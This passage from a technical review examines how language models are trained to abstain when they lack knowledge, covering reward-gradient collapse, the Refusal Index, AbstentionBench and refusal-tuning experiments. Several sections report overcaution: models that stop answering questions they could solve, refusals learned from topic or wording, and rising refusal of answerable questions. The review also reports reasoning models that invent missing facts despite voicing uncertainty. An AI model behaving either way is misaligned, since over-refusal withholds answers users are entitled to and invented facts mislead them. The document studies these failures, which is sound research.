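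Suppose a model answers a question with probability $\alpha$ and each answer earns $m$ points on average. If $v$ is the internal score that sets $\alpha$ through the usual S-shaped function, the gradient is

$$\frac{d}{dv}(\alpha m)=\alpha(1-\alpha)\,m$$

At $\alpha=0.5$ the factor in front of $m$ is 0.25, and at $\alpha=0.01$ it is about 0.01, so training barely pushes a model that has nearly stopped answering to start again, even on questions it would get right. Early in training, when most answers are wrong, the easiest way for the model to improve is to answer less often on all kinds of questions, and it may never recover the answers it loses.

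Developers often add a penalty, called a KL term, for moving away from the starting model, but it can fail to prevent this. *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (Che, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) shows that the penalty's pull on the decision to answer is multiplied by the same factor as the reward's, so both fade together. In the paper's experiments, a model with 1.5 billion parameters took fewer than ten training steps to stop answering questions it could still solve. Its average reward rose towards zero meanwhile, so anyone watching only the reward could mistake this for progress.

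They also found that GRPO can cancel out the trainer's choice of penalty. In a group of eight replies with seven refusals and one answer, dividing by the standard deviation gives the answer an advantage of +2.65 if it is right and −2.65 if it is wrong, whether the penalty for being wrong is 1, 3 or 10. Once answers become rare, the model is in effect trained to answer when its chance of being right is above 1/2, instead of the 3/4 that a penalty of 3 was meant to set.

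Collapse is not inevitable. Their proof assumes, among other things, that answering everything loses points, and it does not formally cover an ordinary language model that uses the same weights to decide whether to answer and to produce the answer. Llama met the assumption about losing points on CRAG, where it would have lost points by answering everything from memory, but it still answered 55% of those questions after *TruthRL* training.

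The two papers propose different fixes. Che and colleagues remove the option to refuse during training. The model always answers and states a confidence $s$. It earns $1-(Y-s)^2$, where $Y$ is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, plus a separate reward for being right. A model that is right 60% of the time averages 0.76 on the first term if it reports 0.6, but only 0.60 if it reports 1. After training, the developer picks a confidence threshold and withholds answers that fall below it.

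Arora and colleagues keep refusal as an option and change the objective. With $P_S$ for the probability of success and $P_E$ for that of an error, they maximise

$$(1-c)\log P_S+c\,\log(1-P_E)$$

The logarithm gets steeper as success becomes rarer, which offsets the vanishing factor. On problems from AIME, a hard mathematics contest, the most cautious setting cut the error rate from 79.1% to 8.9% but also lowered the success rate by 3.1 percentage points. With an initial error rate of 79.1%, the model can have solved at most 20.9% of the problems, so it lost at least a seventh of its correct answers.

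This objective no longer has a sharp threshold. If a model's answers to a question are right with probability $q$ below $c$, the model scores highest by answering a fraction $(1-c)/(1-q)$ of the time. With $c=0.8$ and $q=0.2$, it does best by answering one time in four, whereas under the original reward it would do best by always refusing. The method still outperformed its main rival in mathematics, an earlier form of confidence training close to what Che and colleagues recommend. Arora and colleagues compared the two on two small Qwen3 models and got more right answers at lower error rates with the new method. No one has yet run that comparison on questions where the model lacks a fact.

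## Whether the learned refusal follows the model's knowledge

After refusal training, a model may refuse a question because it lacks the answer, or only because the question resembles those it learned to refuse. A single score often can't distinguish these cases. Suppose a model knows the answers to 90 of 100 science questions and 10 of 100 history questions. If it answers all the science questions and refuses all the history ones, it makes the right choice 180 times out of 200 without using any information about individual facts. The problem shows only when each subject is examined separately, because the model refuses even the 10 history questions it could answer.

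### Clues in the question

*Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts* (Seo, Lee and Yeo, 2025) separates question-side information, such as a question's topic or format, from model-side information, such as whether the model has stored the fact. Seo and colleagues studied classifiers that use a model's activations to predict whether its answer will be wrong. They did not tune the models to refuse, but a model in refusal training has access to the same information. On ParaRel, which Zhang and colleagues used for R-Tuning, Llama 3 8B's accuracy tended towards either 0% or 100%, depending on the domain. A model could therefore learn much of when to refuse from the topic alone.

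The question's format is another clue, since a guess at a yes-or-no question is right half the time. Faulty answer keys add a third clue. If the key lists only physics as Daniel Bernoulli's field, "mathematics" is marked wrong, and the classifier learns to predict errors on questions of that type.

To measure these effects, Seo and colleagues estimate how well a classifier could do from question-side information $s_Q$ alone. They subtract that from its performance $\mathcal{A}$ with both kinds of information, and treat the remainder as the contribution of the model-side information $s_M$:

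$$\mathcal{A}(s_M)\approx\mathcal{A}(s_Q,s_M)-\mathcal{A}(s_Q)$$

If a classifier is right 80% of the time but could reach 70% from the question alone, only the extra 10 points are evidence of self-knowledge. This estimate is rough because self-knowledge and information from the question can overlap. Seo and colleagues found that existing methods rely heavily on clues in the question and that such methods do worse when the questions come from a new source.

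They object to the SelfAware test set for a similar reason. It labels "Do you like to go to the mountains?" unanswerable for every model, however much the model has learned about mountains. UnknownBench has the same limitation. RefuNQ, one of the three UnknownBench tests that Becker and colleagues used, replaces random nouns with invented ones, so a model can do well by spotting words that don't exist.

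### The Refusal Index

Pan and colleagues designed the Refusal Index to measure whether a model's refusals fall on the questions it would get wrong. Let $r_i$ be the model's chance of refusing question $i$ and $w_i$ its chance of getting the question wrong if it has to answer. The index is the rank correlation between the two:

$$\text{RI}=\text{Corr}\big(\text{rank}(r_i),\,\text{rank}(w_i)\big)$$

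The index is 1 if the chance of refusing always rises with the chance of being wrong, and 0 if the two are unrelated. If a model becomes more cautious about every question, its refusal rate rises but its index doesn't change, because the ranking stays the same.

Measuring these probabilities directly would require many answers to every question. Pan and colleagues instead run the test twice. In the first pass, the model may refuse. In the second, they repeat only the questions it refused, with a prompt that requires an answer. Each question then falls into one of four groups, according to whether the model refused it and whether its answer was wrong. (The paper's formal definition counts a refusal as an error, which would build in a correlation, but this procedure avoids that.)

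To get from four counts to a correlation, they assume that each question has two hidden scores, $Z_R$ for the tendency to refuse and $Z_W$ for the tendency to err. The scores follow a joint normal distribution with correlation $\rho$. The model refuses when $Z_R$ exceeds a threshold $\tau_R$ and errs when $Z_W$ exceeds $\tau_W$. The overall refusal and error rates fix the thresholds, and $\rho$ is then the value that best fits the counts. In effect, it solves

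$$P(Z_R>\tau_R,\;Z_W>\tau_W;\;\rho)=\text{share of questions both refused and wrong}$$

and the index is

$$\text{RI}=\frac{6}{\pi}\arcsin\frac{\rho}{2}$$

In the earlier example of 100 questions, the refusal-trained model refused 53 unknown and 12 known questions and answered 28 correctly and 7 incorrectly. If the second pass gives 53 wrong answers and 12 right ones, $\rho$ is about 0.82 and the index about 0.80. A model that refuses 65 questions at random has the same refusal rate but an index of zero.

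Pan and colleagues tested 16 models from 2024 and 2025 as released, without tuning them to refuse, though some developers had included refusals in post-training, as Meta did with Llama 3. The table gives the index for five of the models. In the last two rows, half the questions came from the memory test, because the questions with conflicting or missing information had no reference answers.

| Test | Gemma 3 12B | Qwen3 32B | Qwen2.5 72B | Llama 3.1 70B | Mistral Large | Average |
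|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| From memory | 0.36 | 0.48 | 0.54 | 0.52 | 0.50 | 0.48 |
| Misleading passage | 0.56 | 0.60 | 0.56 | 0.70 | 0.38 | 0.56 |
| Conflicting information | 0.22 | 0.27 | 0.22 | 0.17 | 0.34 | 0.24 |
| No answer in passage | 0.12 | 0.24 | 0.40 | 0.31 | 0.52 | 0.32 |

These models do better than chance at choosing which questions to refuse, but they still make many mistakes. With an index of 0.48, the model in the example would refuse 65 questions, about 47 unknown and 18 known. It would answer about 22 of the rest correctly and 13 incorrectly, instead of 28 and 7.

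On SimpleQA, a model's accuracy explained only about a quarter of the variation in its index, and its size was not strongly related to the index. The developer mattered more. Anthropic's Claude models scored highest, and most Qwen models scored above what their accuracy predicted, while Google's Gemini, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and Zhipu's GLM-4.5 models scored below. Pan and colleagues infer that training data and methods matter more than scale. This is plausible, but they did not vary the training, so the comparison can't show which part of it helped.

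The index was fairly stable across more and less cautious prompts. Across four prompts and five models, its standard deviation averaged 9% of its mean, compared with 22% for SimpleQA's F1. Gemma 3 12B was an exception at 23%. Model rankings were less stable, with an agreement of 0.47 across eight test settings, on a scale where 1 is perfect and random rankings score 0.25.

However, a high index doesn't show why a model refuses. The model that refuses all history questions and answers all science questions would have an index of about 0.95, because it mostly refuses questions it would get wrong. The index distinguishes selective from indiscriminate refusal, but to tell whether refusals follow the model's knowledge or the question's topic, one would have to compute it within groups of similar questions.

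The same formula gives a rough index for R-Tuning's replacement version if the untuned model's answers are used in place of the second pass. For LLaMA 7B, this index is about 0.55 on new ParaRel domains and 0.2 on new MMLU subjects, where lucky guesses lower it.

### AbstentionBench and reasoning models

Kirichenko and colleagues built AbstentionBench to cover many more ways in which a question can lack a definite answer. It groups more than 35,000 questions from 20 datasets into six scenarios.

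| Scenario | Why the model should abstain |
|---|---|
| Answer unknown | Nobody has a documented, generally accepted answer |
| False premise | The question assumes something untrue |
| Stale | The answer may have changed since the model's training |
| Subjective | The answer depends on personal views or experience |
| Underspecified context | The facts supplied leave out something essential |
| Underspecified intent | It is unclear what the user wants to know |

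A user may ask how much medicine to give a dog, stating the prescribed dose per kilogram but not the dog's weight. To make similarly incomplete questions in mathematics and science, Kirichenko and colleagues took existing problems and removed all the text before the final question. They count a reply as an abstention if it expresses uncertainty, points out what is missing or answers only in part, which is broader than the refusals in most tuning studies. A small Llama model judges the replies, and its judgments matched human labels 88% of the time.

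AbstentionBench's labels don't depend on what a particular model knows. Even for stale questions from the FreshQA dataset, the researchers used a single date for every model. The benchmark can therefore show whether a model abstains across different kinds of defective question, but not whether its abstentions match the gaps in its own memory.

The researchers tested 20 models from 2024 and early 2025, all trained in the ordinary way. GPT-4o and Qwen 2.5 32B had the highest average recall, the share of unanswerable questions on which a model abstained. Recall ranged from near perfect on a set of questions with unknown answers to almost zero on MediQ, a medical dataset. Llama models with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters had almost the same average recall. If abstention were a single skill that improved with general ability, we would expect larger models to do clearly better and recall to vary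 less between datasets.

Comparing versions of Tülu 3, an open model released at several stages of training, shows where some of this variation arises. Supervised tuning and preference training improved abstention in most scenarios, but supervised tuning sharply reduced it on questions with underspecified contexts, possibly because the data contained few such questions. Reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers then reduced abstention overall.

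Kirichenko and colleagues also compared two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 Distill Llama 70B and s1.1 32B, with the instruction-tuned models they were built from, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 2.5 32B respectively. Reasoning training lowered abstention by 24% on average, even in mathematics and science, where it improved accuracy on answerable questions. When the researchers let s1.1 reason for longer, accuracy rose, while abstention stayed flat or fell. Varying the reasoning effort of OpenAI's o1 gave mixed results, so longer reasoning doesn't always have this effect.

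The model often expressed uncertainty in its reasoning text and then gave a definite answer, sometimes after inventing the missing information. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) similarly reports that a model's activations contain information about whether a problem can be solved, even when the model doesn't abstain. These findings suggest that the failure lies partly in how the model responds to uncertainty, which training can change. In AbstentionBench, a system prompt describing when to abstain raised recall without significantly lowering precision (the share of abstentions that were appropriate).

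These models are now old, and the 24% figure comes from only two pairs. Shi and colleagues' experiment is a stronger reason to expect the problem in later models trained only for correctness, because replacing a tenth of the training problems restored much of the lost refusal.

### Tracing refusals to single training examples

In *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) traced abstention to individual examples in an ordinary instruction-tuning set. They tuned four small base models (OLMo 2 1B and 7B, Qwen3.5 2B and Gemma 3 4B) on 64,000 examples from the Tülu 3 collection. They then estimated how each example affected the probability of abstaining on 300 separate questions, most of which had unknown answers or false premises.

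Their estimate uses an influence function. Let $f$ be the average log-probability of the desired abstentions, $\mathcal{L}(z)$ the loss on training example $z$, and $H$ a matrix describing the curvature of the training loss. Then

$$\mathcal{I}_f(z)=-\nabla f^{\top}H^{-1}\,\nabla\mathcal{L}(z)$$

A positive value means that giving the example slightly more weight is predicted to make abstention more likely. GRAIT uses a similar gradient comparison, but without $H^{-1}$, which adjusts for how sharply the loss changes in different directions. With two weights, $\nabla f=(1,0)$, $\nabla\mathcal{L}(z)=(-2,3)$ and $H$ set to the identity matrix, the influence is 2. Training on the example raises the first weight, which makes abstention more likely.

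In one example with positive influence, the prompt is a request for the social security number of Alice from Wonderland, and the reply is a refusal because she is fictional. In one with negative influence, the question is whether two pieces of music are similar "or not something you know", and the reply is a vague comparison. Luo and colleagues call the two ends of the ranking "helpful" and "harmful".

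They took the 1,600 examples at each end (2.5% of the data), made one of four changes to them, and retrained the models from the start. The changes were deleting the examples, doubling their weight, replacing the responses with abstentions, and replacing the responses with statements of willingness to comply. The questions and the order of the data stayed the same. They also applied each change to randomly chosen examples.

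Deleting or upweighting examples had weak, inconsistent effects, sometimes in the wrong direction. Using larger weights or more examples did not make these effects reliable. Rewriting the responses as abstentions consistently raised abstention, and the opposite rewriting lowered it. The effect generally grew as the number of rewritten examples increased from 800 to 1,600 to 3,200.

The table shows abstention recall, precision and accuracy, in that order, as percentages. Accuracy here appears to be the share of correct decisions about whether to abstain.

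| Model | Original data | Random examples rewritten | "Helpful" examples rewritten | "Harmful" examples rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 1B | 35.4 / 66.3 / 63.6 | 38.5 / 66.3 / 63.7 | 43.0 / 63.1 / 63.4 | 49.0 / 61.7 / 63.0 |
| Qwen3.5 2B | 47.5 / 74.6 / 69.1 | 47.6 / 67.2 / 66.3 | 56.1 / 69.4 / 70.6 | 63.2 / 63.8 / 68.5 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 42.0 / 72.5 / 66.8 | 47.5 / 72.3 / 68.6 | 62.8 / 66.0 / 66.7 | 49.3 / 71.7 / 68.2 |
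| OLMo 2 7B | 46.9 / 77.0 / 70.1 | 50.2 / 72.7 / 69.5 | 59.7 / 70.7 / 70.2 | 63.3 / 67.7 / 70.0 |

Luo and colleagues' result directly supports the idea that changing the training targets changes the model's behaviour. Kang and colleagues had shown this with short question sets, and Luo and colleagues show it within a broad tuning mixture. Deleting a response only removes that example from training, and thousands of ordinary answers remain. Rewriting the response also trains the model towards the opposite behaviour on the same question.

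Rewriting the "harmful" examples did not make the models much better at choosing when to abstain. It raised OLMo 2 7B's recall by 16 points but left its accuracy almost unchanged. The three scores imply that the model also abstained on about 24% of answerable questions, up from about 11%. On these figures, the over-refusal offset nearly all of the gain, though Luo and colleagues describe it as minor.

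The improvement also varied by type of question, and was largest for questions with unknown answers or false premises, which made up most of the 300 target questions. For questions with underspecified contexts, rewriting influential examples often worked less well than rewriting random ones. Luo and colleagues see this as evidence that the models hadn't simply learned to refuse everything. It also suggests that the models didn't learn a general skill of noticing missing information.

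The rewriting also didn't depend on what a model knew, since nobody checked whether it could answer the questions. A ranking computed with OLMo 2 1B also worked on the other three models, which makes sense because a false premise is false for every model. Luo and colleagues' experiment shows how models learn to refuse types of question, but leaves open how they learn to refuse questions about facts they don't know.

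### Inside CRaFT-tuned models

In *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*, Son, Kim and colleagues (2026) looked for a representation of missing knowledge in models tuned with CRaFT. They gave Llama 3 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and Gemma 2 9B safety training after CRaFT, and compared the results with those from the original instruction-tuned models.

They wrote 213 pairs of prompts that differ mainly in whether the model can answer. One prompt might ask how to find the phone number of an invented organisation, and its partner asks the same about a real one. At each layer $\ell$, the average difference in activations $h_\ell$ gives a direction associated with refusal:

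$$d_\ell=\frac{1}{213}\sum_{i=1}^{213}\big[h_\ell(x_i^{\text{refuse}})-h_\ell(x_i^{\text{answer}})\big]$$

A simple probe on the activations distinguished the two kinds of prompt about 95% to 96% of the time in both the original and the tuned models. The activations therefore already reflected the difference before CRaFT, and the tuning hardly changed how easily a probe could detect it. *Fine-Tuned LLMs Know They Don't Know* reached a similar conclusion for models that had stopped admitting ignorance.

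Much of the knowledge direction reflects refusal in general, and this part is already strong in the early and middle layers. The part specific to missing knowledge becomes pronounced only in the last few layers, where it favours words such as "presently" over legal and privacy terms. Adding the direction to the activations for answerable prompts made the tuned models refuse more often, though the effect was small for Gemma. Son and colleagues suggest that a model first commits to refusing and then specifies the reason. If so, the stated reason isn't proof of what caused the refusal. It may still not be an afterthought, because the probe could already separate the prompts in earlier layers.

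The choice of prompts limits what the results can show about knowledge. The prompts that the models should refuse concern fictional, non-existent or unverifiable things, so the probe may detect an invented name rather than a lack of knowledge. Son and colleagues also kept only the pairs for which all six models, tuned and untuned, refused one prompt and answered the other as intended. This makes the comparison cleaner but excludes every case in which CRaFT taught a model to refuse something it had previously answered.

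The behavioural tests are better evidence about such cases. The table gives right and wrong answers per 100 questions before and after CRaFT, without the later safety training.

| Model | TriviaQA, original | TriviaQA, CRaFT | Natural Questions, original | Natural Questions, CRaFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 63.1 / 19.8 | 51.6 / 8.7 | 26.5 / 42.1 | 18.3 / 21.0 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 45.3 / 30.3 | 43.8 / 11.0 | 13.1 / 52.1 | 15.6 / 30.3 |
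| Gemma 2 9B | 68.2 / 19.6 | 53.3 / 9.2 | 26.3 / 33.9 | 20.3 / 24.4 |

On TriviaQA, Qwen gave 19 fewer wrong answers and lost only 1.4 right ones. It would have lost about 12 right answers by refusing the same number of extra questions at random. The other two models also chose what to refuse better than chance, but lost many more right answers. On Natural Questions, Qwen gave more right answers than before, while Gemma's choice of what to refuse was barely better than random. The same method can thus make some models refuse much more selectively than others.

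### A general skill or a learned pattern

The best evidence that refusal can follow a model's own knowledge comes from experiments that changed the training labels. As a control, Kang and colleagues attached refusals to questions regardless of familiarity, and the resulting refusals did not depend on familiarity. Cheng and colleagues found that a model refused more accurately when trained on its own labels than on another model's. If the models had learned only topics or wording, the source of the labels would have mattered less. Both studies tuned models for refusal and tested them on factual questions, so they are more relevant here than results on invented concepts.

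There is also good evidence that the learned behaviour depends on the setting in which it was trained. The refusals that Yang and colleagues trained hardly carried over to multiple-choice questions. Li and colleagues used an unsound comparison to support their claim that practice with supplied texts also helps with questions answered from memory. *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports a more extreme case, in which only half of the training prompts told the model to say "I don't know" to unanswerable questions. When the researchers removed this instruction from all the test prompts, accuracy on unanswerable questions fell to zero.

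That model had learned to refuse in response to the instruction. A high refusal rate under the training prompt can therefore disappear completely when the prompt changes, though Suresh and colleagues' supervised models refused most unanswerable visual questions without any instruction.

These findings make sense if refusal training links the words "I don't know" to whatever signal best separates the questions to refuse from the questions to answer in the training data. That signal may be a topic, a question format, an instruction or something about the model's own recall. Training on labels from the model's own answers makes recall a more useful signal, but it doesn't remove the others. Current methods can teach refusal that partly follows a model's knowledge on questions like those in training, but there is only weak evidence that they teach a skill that applies to any kind of knowledge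 gap.

Even a signal from the model's own recall is an imperfect guide to truth. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* gives the example of a model saying Barack Obama was born in Chicago. The model has learned a real association between Obama and Chicago, which helps it answer where he studied but leads to the wrong birthplace. To identify such errors, the researchers blocked the model from using the subject's name and measured how much its predictions changed. They classed an error as driven by association if it depended on the subject more than correct answers did on average.

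In Llama 3 8B, the activations for errors driven by association largely overlapped with those for right answers. Existing detectors scored between 0.48 and 0.69 at telling the two apart, where 0.5 is chance, compared with 0.86 to 0.93 for other errors. Even after refusal training on errors driven by association, the model refused to answer in only 33% of new cases.

About 16% of Llama's errors were of this harder kind, but the share depended on how well known the subject was. It was about 1% for the people and things with the fewest Wikipedia views and about 29% for those with the most. A model that learns to refuse when it recalls little will therefore avoid many mistakes about obscure subjects but still make confident ones about famous subjects.
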